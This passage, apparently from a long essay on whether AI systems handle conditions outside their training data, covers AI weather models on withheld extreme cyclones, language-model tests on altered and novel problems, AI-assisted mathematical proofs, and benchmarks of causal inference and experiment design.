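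These results are compatible. CLIP seems to need some drawings in its training data, but it can do without close matches for the drawings in the test. It may be combining what it learned from sketches of cats with what it learned from photographs of dogs, a possibility that Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open. If so, wider data does bring new conditions inside the training distribution, as the sceptic suspects, but a modest sample of each condition is enough for the model to handle many cases outside that sample. That would help developers, because collecting some examples of a new condition is much cheaper than collecting every case, but it wouldn't help with conditions for which they have no examples.

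### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In weather forecasting, the most important case may be one that has never occurred. An AI weather model learns from decades of records to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and it forecasts several days ahead by using each prediction as the next starting point. The strongest storms are rare in those records, and climate change could bring stronger ones. Forecasters can't test a model on a storm that hasn't happened yet, so in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deleted the strong storms from the training data and then tested the models on real ones.

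The researchers trained FourCastNet, a model from the chip company Nvidia, on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and lower air pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. The researchers removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which is roughly the same as removing all storms of Categories 3 to 5.

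This removed a quarter of the data, which alone might make a model worse. As a control, the researchers trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong storms kept. For two more versions, they removed strong storms from only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, for 25 models in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

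Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023, was one of those storms. The models trained with strong storms forecast its strengthening fairly well, although about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5 in this data. The models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and none of their five-day forecasts had the pressure falling below 980.

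The results for all 20 storms were similar. When the models trained without strong storms started from a weak storm, they predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then very little more once its pressure neared 988 hPa. When they started from a storm that was already stronger than anything tropical in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Removing a random quarter of the data did no comparable damage, so the missing storms must have caused the failure.

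The training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988, from storms outside the tropics, but those examples did not help the models with Category 5 cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones are driven by the heat released when water vapour condenses. Outside the tropics, very low pressure can also come with modest winds.

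Training on tropical storms in another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms correctly forecast that all 13 Category 5 storms tested there would strengthen, and for 3 of them did about as well as the models trained on everything. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also forecast strengthening there. This was surprising, because the input data implicitly encodes location, and a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in particular places.

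In a real cyclone, the winds and the pressure gradient balance each other in a known way. The models trained on all the data made good forecasts, but within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre they violated this balance roughly as badly as the models that failed. A weather model can evidently be useful within the range of its training data without having learned this basic physical constraint.

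The experiment covers only one model and one kind of extreme weather. It also removed Category 3 and 4 storms from the training data along with Category 5, so the model had to extrapolate further than it would for a typical record-breaking storm. A model trained on the full record might be able to forecast a storm slightly stronger than any before it. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in similar ways, but they say that other kinds of extreme weather need to be tested separately.

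### Weather models in 2026

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres across. The maximum for that area in the models' training data was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

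Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, so GraphCast could have learned from those. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 millimetres in twelve hours. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed. They call learning from other regions translocation, and found no evidence that the models could extrapolate from weaker storms.

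This test is harder to interpret than the cyclone experiment, though, because capping the rainfall replaces examples of heavy rain with false ones, in which conditions that should produce heavy rain produce only 30 millimetres. The lower forecast shows that what GraphCast learns about rain elsewhere affects its predictions for Dubai, but a model trained on the capped data would probably underestimate the storm even if it could have extrapolated from accurate data.

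Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how current models handle extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the main European physics-based model still consistently beat leading AI models on record-breaking weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, with the European weather centre's physics-based equivalent. The best AI model, FGN, forecast storm paths better than the physics-based model for about 90% of the 41 cyclones studied from 2025.

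But these studies measured different things. A cyclone's path depends mostly on common large-scale winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues included every storm of hurricane strength, most of which would have resembled storms in the training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but not on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

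FGN also underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based model predicted more accurately. The rarity of such winds may not be the main reason, because the historical reconstruction used to train these models also understates cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that further training on better data had not removed the bias.

A more specialised remedy, training on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data, appears to have worked for WeatherNext Cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model predicts storm intensity better than a specialised regional physics model. The developers have run WeatherNext Cyclones live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted it. The developers made the comparison themselves, but the adoption is some evidence that professionals find the forecasts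 useful. The model might still fail on a storm stronger than any in its database.

### From test scores to customers

A controlled experiment can identify the cause of a failure. Sun and colleagues had a control with the same amount of data, so they could attribute the failure to the missing storms. An ordinary forecasting error has many more possible explanations. But because the experimenter chooses the difficult conditions, the experiment can't measure how often they occur in use.

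How much a drop in accuracy on a constructed test matters in practice depends on how many real cases resemble the test. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% of the time in the test. If 2% of its real cases resemble the test, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%, and the owner may never notice the difference. If half do, accuracy falls to 77.5% and the product may be unusable.

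Customers also compare a product with the alternatives. An AI weather model that predicts most storm tracks better than a physics-based model, with much less computing, is worth having even if it predicts record-breaking heat less well. A weather service can run both. A buyer who chose an image classifier by its score on the old ImageNet test would usually have chosen well, because the new images lowered every network's score but barely changed their ranking.

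Developers can often repair a weakness once a test has exposed it, as the cyclone database suggests. The cost of the repair matters commercially, but accuracy figures don't include it. A vendor that has to collect new data for every customer has a much less attractive business than one that can sell the same model to everyone, even if both products are equally accurate.

The most worrying failures for a vendor are rare, expensive and hard to detect in advance. One missed hurricane could damage a vendor's reputation more than years of slightly inaccurate temperature forecasts. The FourCastNet models trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones, so a forecasting agency that relied on those scores would have had no warning of the weakness before the first Category 5 storm. However, an agency that also ran a physics-based model would have seen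 the two forecasts disagree.

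## Tests of language models on unfamiliar problems

Developers of language models rarely publish their training text, so when a model solves a problem, outsiders can't easily tell whether it worked out the answer or had trained on something very similar. Researchers have tried to get around this by altering well-known problems or inventing new ones.

### Kiwis and other distractions

The 2017 test that Marcus cited, in which one irrelevant sentence misled question-answering programs, predates large language models. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on more than twenty language models in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

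Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into their training data. Scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for a model called Gemma2-9B, but luck alone can produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores over fifty such sets can differ by about 18 points.

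Another change, adding an irrelevant detail to a problem, lowered accuracy more. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Models had to work out how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Details like this lowered every model's accuracy, by up to 65% for the weakest and by about 17% for o1-preview, the strongest model tested.

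Nearly every number in a school arithmetic problem matters, so using all of them is a good shortcut, but it fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. The models seem to have relied on this shortcut to some extent. But the best model lost much less accuracy than the weakest, which suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve.

### A small network and a letter game

OpenAI had trained o1-preview to write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University, examined whether such steps are real reasoning or an imitation of reasoning in the training data. Zhao's team trained small networks from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what the networks had learned from.

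Each problem started with a short string of letters, such as APPL. One operation moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, giving NCCY. Another moved the first letter to the end, giving PPLA. The network had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

The model got every answer right on the combinations it had trained on, but only 0.01% right on a new combination of the same two operations. It also failed when the strings were shorter or longer than those in its training data. Sometimes it wrote correct steps and then gave a wrong answer. A very small amount of further training on the new combination fixed the problem. Similarly, CLIP seems to need only a modest sample of drawings to handle many others.

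Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, objected in a 2025 blog post that tiny networks can't tell us much about commercial models, because reasoning may appear only in much larger models and may depend on language. That seems right. The main network had four layers and was trained only on letter strings, so it had no other data from which to learn what it means to do one thing after another. The experiment shows that a network can write plausible steps without having learned a general procedure, but not that large models do the same.

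### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested full-sized models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

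On easy puzzles, models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than ordinary ones. On moderately hard puzzles they did better, and on the hardest ones both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models also began to write less near the point of failure, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the reasoning models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with an AI model and later described it as a joke, but it contains two serious objections. The largest Hanoi puzzles have solutions too long for the models' output limits, and models did well when he asked for a short program that would print the moves. In another puzzle, people have to cross a river in a small boat. The experimenters marked the models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs of people and a boat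 for three, which have no solution.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the models had already failed on the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves. The output limit explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen, and the models were already failing at about eight or ten disks.

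A better explanation is that small error rates compound over many moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake (0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08). In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves and had several copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake. The model had been told which strategy to follow, so the experiment tested whether it could carry out a strategy, not whether it could find one. The result does suggest that the collapse was mostly a problem of reliability over long sequences, and that software around the model can fix it.

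### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the first grid in a pair might contain scattered blue shapes, and the second the same shapes with the largest turned red. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the pairs, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Each task has its own rule, and the tasks used for scoring are not public.

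ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and a single task often combines several of them. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (preview of o3, December 2024) |
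| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model at release, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The early ARC-AGI-2 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the later one comes from *GPT-5.6 Series* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score at release.

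*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The two scores differ because they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its chosen action and manages its record of earlier moves. The foundation uses its Standard harness for every company's models, so the 62.7% scored with that harness is the right figure for comparisons. The harness that produced 99.9% used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment. A long game can produce more text than a model can use at once, so it matters a great deal how well the harness selects what to keep.

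The 99.9% is therefore an imperfect measure of what the neural network has learned, since the software contributed to it. This hardly matters to customers, because companies sell the model and the software together.

These scores are evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, that a model fails whenever the rule is new. The scored tasks were hidden, and the best models now solve most of them. But the format was not new. The o3 preview had trained on three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 practice tasks, and any developer can invent thousands of similar grids or games. On all three tests, models scored near zero at first and much higher within months or a few years. The same pattern would also appear if developers had to prepare their models for each new kind of task.

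### Open problems in mathematics

A language model can't have seen the solution to an unsolved problem in its training data, but researchers sometimes think a problem is unsolved when a solution has already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

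In May 2026, however, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called the result the first AI proof that would probably have been published in the top journal if humans alone had produced it.

Among the sceptics, the blogger vzocca wrote in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the proof already existed and only the combination was new. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted by a reader on Marcus's blog, believed that a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time on the problem as they spent studying the model's solution. Both may well be right, but many human discoveries also combine known techniques. The small network in the letter game couldn't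 handle new combinations.

In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

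Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checking programs. Checking the statement matters because a computer can confirm a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Few people expected AI to help prove the Riemann Hypothesis this soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had put the chance of AI solving one more Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10%. As thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* points out, people had also named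 this problem in advance. That answers an earlier suspicion that AI companies were picking famous problems that happened to be easy for AI.

Alpöge chose the starting ideas, so this was not a test of a model working alone, though he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

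### The exponential time hypothesis

On 30 October 2026 the news agency AFP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how fast computers can solve a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose there are n switches, each on or off, and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis is that their worst-case time must still grow exponentially, like cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1.

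OpenAI's paper describes an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and Anthropic published a separate refutation at almost the same time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. In the AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi said he was surprised, and Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

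*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that human reviewers had not reached a verdict by 7 November. Both proofs had passed checks in Lean. Neither company had formally connected its own model of a computer to the standard one, but outside researchers had done so a few days earlier. The reviewers still had to agree that the formal definitions matched the textbook hypothesis, and to check a sharper claim in OpenAI's paper that the Lean proof did not fully cover.

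The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that he now presumes any proof directly from either company is correct unless he learns otherwise. That presumption is reasonable given how earlier proofs have held up, but it doesn't replace the review. The disproof is very probably right, but the people best placed to judge it have not yet confirmed it.

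If the AI's disproof of the hypothesis stands, it will count against the idea that language models only repeat what is common in their training text. Hundreds of papers assume that the hypothesis is true, so a system that simply followed the majority of its sources would not be expected to conclude the opposite. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara said about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

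In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also published proofs that the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, is much harder to compute than the determinant. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any power of n. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lower limit on that number grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)), leaving out constants. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either limit. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but that nobody had publicly documented a full human review.

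None of this will bring in much revenue directly. Alkan cites outside estimates that the computer-checked version of the faster 3-SAT algorithm would outperform existing methods only on problems with more than about 10^2,389 variables, which is too many for any computer to store.

### Practice, search and checking

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that language models cope well with unfamiliar problems, because mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check whether an answer is right. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, giving a model thousands of problems and rewarding the methods that work. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes this training as ideally suited to mathematics but difficult to perfect in creative writing or ethics, where nobody can define the right answer objectively.

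Being able to check proofs also makes it possible to search for a correct one through many attempts. OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and the checker never makes a mistake, then 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. Without a checker, the user would have no way to find the five or so correct proofs among the 50,000.

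Search can only be part of the explanation. A program that chose steps at random would never reach a long proof, however many copies ran, so the model must have a reasonable chance of producing useful new ideas. The experts' comments suggest that these ideas are often within reach of existing work. For example, an OpenAI proof extended Henry Yuen's work on quantum games. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own paper stopped. It then uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know collectively. Few mathematicians know all those fields, but a language model has trained on the literature of each.

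The models may have had more direct help in some cases. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from rival mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company had started its effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Knowing that a problem is within reach is itself a useful hint. That does not explain the work on the Riemann Hypothesis, where Alpöge and Claude had no finished proof to follow.

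The sceptic's explanation is therefore plausible, but accepting it means abandoning part of the argument for a winter, which ties a system's reliability to its training data. In mathematics, the reliability comes from the checker, so the model can be wrong most of the time without anyone relying on a false proof. The same should hold to a lesser degree wherever answers are easy to check, as in parts of programming. It doesn't hold for legal strategy or hiring decisions, and much of the work that investors hope to automate is closer to those. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

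Language models may have a general ability to handle new situations, or they may just have become very good at certain kinds of task. Proving another famous theorem won't settle the question, because we would expect more proofs in either case. A better test would give a model that is no longer being trained a kind of task that nobody has used for training or testing. The model would get only a few attempts and no automatic checker, and people would judge the results afterwards. The test's designers should choose the tasks without looking at what current models get wrong. ARC-AGI's designers aim for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, which partly explains the low initial scores.

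If the model did about as well on the new tasks as on familiar ones that people find equally hard, that would be strong evidence of a general ability. If it did badly, and improved only after its developers trained it on similar tasks, the sceptics would be right about the models even though the theorems are true. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months doesn't settle the question, because the higher score came from a new model whose developers had known the format since March.

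## Experiments on cause and effect

The claim that deep learning lacks causal understanding might mean that a system doesn't know what causes what, that it can't infer causes from the evidence it is given, or that it can't choose the experiments that would reveal them. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Most pharmacists know that some antihistamines cause drowsiness, for example, but few could design the trial that established it. Language models also perform very differently on the three abilities, so the claim should be judged separately for each.

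### Recalling known causes

In the simplest kind of test, a model has to decide which of two variables affects the other. For altitude and temperature, it chooses between "changing the altitude changes the temperature" and "changing the temperature changes the altitude". The first is right, because a town higher up a mountain is colder, but heating a town doesn't change its altitude.

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, tested language models on the Tübingen pairs, a public collection of 108 pairs of real variables. Earlier programs had used measurements to try to infer which variable in each pair causes the other. The language models were given only the variables' names and were highly accurate.

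In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues deny that such a score shows any causal inference. A researcher can work out from thermometer readings at many heights that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can learn this from a Wikipedia article. In their view, a model learns correlations among written statements about causes and recites them when asked. Text also contains false causal claims, which would explain why models get some causal questions right and others wrong.

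One example is a published correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has, both relative to population. National wealth probably explains both. A model can easily get this case right because people have written about it, but that is no evidence that it could correctly explain a correlation nobody has discussed.

A model might even have memorised the test. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) suggests checking for this by showing the model part of a published test and asking for the rest. If the model reproduces the missing part exactly, memorisation is the most plausible explanation. *DMCD* (2026) presents a method in which a language model drafts a causal diagram from descriptions of the variables, and its probes found no evidence that the model had memorised the right diagrams. The model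 seems to have worked from what the descriptions meant.

When it comes to recalling known causes, the claim that deep learning lacks causal understanding is wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a drug causes drowsiness has little reason to mind that the model learned the answer from text, since most pharmacists did too. However, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that models tend to memorise the patterns that appear most often in their training text, so they will probably be least reliable about causes that are obscure, recently discovered or widely misreported.

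### Inferring causes from evidence

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the subject matter from the problems by using letters for variables. In their test, Corr2Cause, a model must decide whether a causal conclusion follows from a list of correlations. For example, a short item in this format could describe a closed system of three variables, A, B and C, in which A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The model would have to decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

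If A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, both must be causes of C. If C caused both A and B, or carried an effect from one to the other, A and B would be correlated. This reasoning assumes that there are no hidden variables and that no two effects cancel exactly. The conclusion would not follow if A and B were correlated and became independent only among cases with the same value of C, because C might then be the cause of both.

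Seventeen language models did badly as measured by the F1 score, which rises when a model finds valid conclusions and falls when it accepts invalid ones. A perfect score is 100. Random guessing scored 20, GPT-4 scored 29 and the best model scored 33. GPT-4 classified 65% of the items correctly, but it would have got 85% by answering "invalid" every time.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models, training them further on about 200,000 examples of the task. The best F1 score rose to 95. But when they reversed the alphabet in the test items, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, that model's score fell to 68, and the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47. Rewording the conclusions without changing their meaning cut the best model's score to 55. Cause and effect don't depend on which letters name the variables, so the models must have relied heavily on patterns in the names and wording.

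Models have since improved on these scores. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through the PC algorithm, a standard procedure, one question at a time. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the link between any two that are independent, and then uses arguments like the one about A, B and C to work out the direction of the remaining links. All five models improved, and the improvement held up when the researchers changed the names and wording.

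Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) ran a similar experiment on reasoning models in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when one prompt described the whole algorithm and 84 when four prompts covered its stages separately. Both scores are far above GPT-4's 29. However, because the prompts supplied the method, these experiments tested whether a model could carry out a causal procedure, not whether it would use one unprompted.

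CLadder, also from 2023, gives the model a causal diagram and some probabilities, and asks a yes-or-no question. In a simplified item, a made-up condition called zup directly causes another called quem, and nothing else affects either. Quem occurs in 30% of cases without zup and 60% of cases with it. The question is whether causing zup would make quem more likely, and the correct answer is yes. *CRAwDAD* (2025) explains that some CLadder items use invented variables like these and others contradict common knowledge, so that recalled facts won't help.

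*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites the original study of a causal reasoning test, in which GPT-3.5 got 52% of questions right and GPT-4 got 62%. Guessing would get about 50%. Reasoning models now regularly exceed 90%, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that such scores show causal reasoning. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text, even when the question lists seven. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no knowledge of causation, got 87% right after training on surface features of the questions. And when the researchers deleted the causal diagram and the background conditions, without which the questions have no definite answer, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most about four percentage points.

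The deletion result also has a more innocent explanation. A person who read that quem is twice as common with zup, and saw no diagram, might reasonably assume the simplest diagram and answer yes. However, Clarke and colleagues also found that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual questions. That is a serious failure if the test is sound. But it is odd that models that can prove hard theorems do no better than guessing on short formal problems, and faulty or ambiguous questions would produce the same pattern.

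Newly generated systems make better tests. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the direct causes of an outcome in simulated systems whose variables have random strings for names. Suppose raising P by 1 raises Q by 2, raising Q by 1 raises the outcome by 3, and P has no other effect. If an experimenter raises P by 1 and lets Q respond, the outcome rises by 6. If she raises P but holds Q fixed, the outcome doesn't change, which shows that P is not a direct cause.

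The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, a set of experimental results for each of 15 systems. When the other variables had been held fixed in the experiments, the model found exactly the right causes in 14 systems. When the other variables had been free to respond, it succeeded in only 9, even though it could order more experiments. Fifteen systems is a small sample, but the variables had random names, so the model couldn't have got 14 right from memory.

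*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger set of models. Each question specified the effect to measure in a simulated system, and the model had to request the right data and interpret it. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly in at least one software set-up, while simple rule-based policies answered 51% to 56% correctly.

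The claim was fair for inference in 2023 but is now too strong. The best models can draw correct causal conclusions about unfamiliar systems when given a clear question and suitable evidence. But a model may still accept evidence that answers a different question without noticing the mismatch.

### Choosing experiments

Chen and colleagues' harder test starts with a production system, such as a greenhouse, whose output has dropped. The model receives a report that lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, with their units and usual ranges. It may run 15 experiments. In each, it either records 400 units as they currently run or sets any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It then recommends new settings and explains the fault, for example by naming the signal that marks the hidden cause. The settings pass if, in simulation, they achieve at least 90% of the improvement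 from the best known repair.

The report sounds realistic, but a program has assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of greenhouses doesn't reveal the answer. The existing records can also be misleading. For example, if staff mostly open the vents when the plants are already struggling, open vents will be correlated with poor yields even though opening them helps. A model that relies on this correlation will close the vents when it should open them.

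GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the best at answering causal questions, did so in under 4%. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems whose faults had two independent causes.

| | Share of systems repaired |
|---|---|
| Random choice of controls and settings | 13% |
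| Script that ranks controls by correlation, then tests them | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% |

These figures include all working repairs, whether or not the explanation was right. The script was allowed the same number of experiments as the models and uses no language model, so its result weakens the case for marketing such a model as a scientist. But the script was no better than the models at explaining faults or at repairing two causes at once.

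Some of the failures were not about causation. The GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half of their investigations ever tried a working repair. The rest usually lacked a second control or the right setting. Memory also mattered, because the standard test gives a model only its latest result and its own notes. With the full history, Astra's success rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

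Liu and colleagues also had models choose their own experiments on a fixed budget. They traced 94.5% of the errors to the experiments and the rest to the interpretation of results. That split probably overstates how well the models interpret results, because the scoring assigns each error to the earliest step that failed. If a model never tests a variable, the scoring can't show whether it would have misread the result.

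With 125 times the budget, Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 78% of systems, up from 17%. It tested more variables but still almost never held the others fixed. When the prompt included a five-step written procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between about three and five per system, and their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and solved all 15 systems in its set.

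The critics' claim holds up best here. Most models are poor at choosing experiments, and failing to hold other variables fixed shows a poor understanding of what makes a comparison causal. But Astra has overcome this weakness in small simulated systems, so it isn't a limit on deep learning as such. Performance varies similarly between models on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires exploration. Meanwhile, developers can put a procedure for experiments into the prompt or the surrounding software, which is easy when they know in advance what kind of experiment the job needs. Researchers often have no list of candidate causes, and neither benchmark tests whether a model could draw one up.

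### Learning to experiment from records

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed how a system trained mainly to predict text can learn to experiment, which may seem surprising given Pearl's argument about passive data. A learner can acquire a strategy for experimenting from records of other people's experiments, then use it to gather new evidence and find causes it didn't know in advance.

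In one experiment, a small network was trained to imitate an expert in simulated systems of five variables, A to E. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to raise one chosen variable as far as possible. The causal links were different in every system, so copying the expert's final move from an earlier system wouldn't work.

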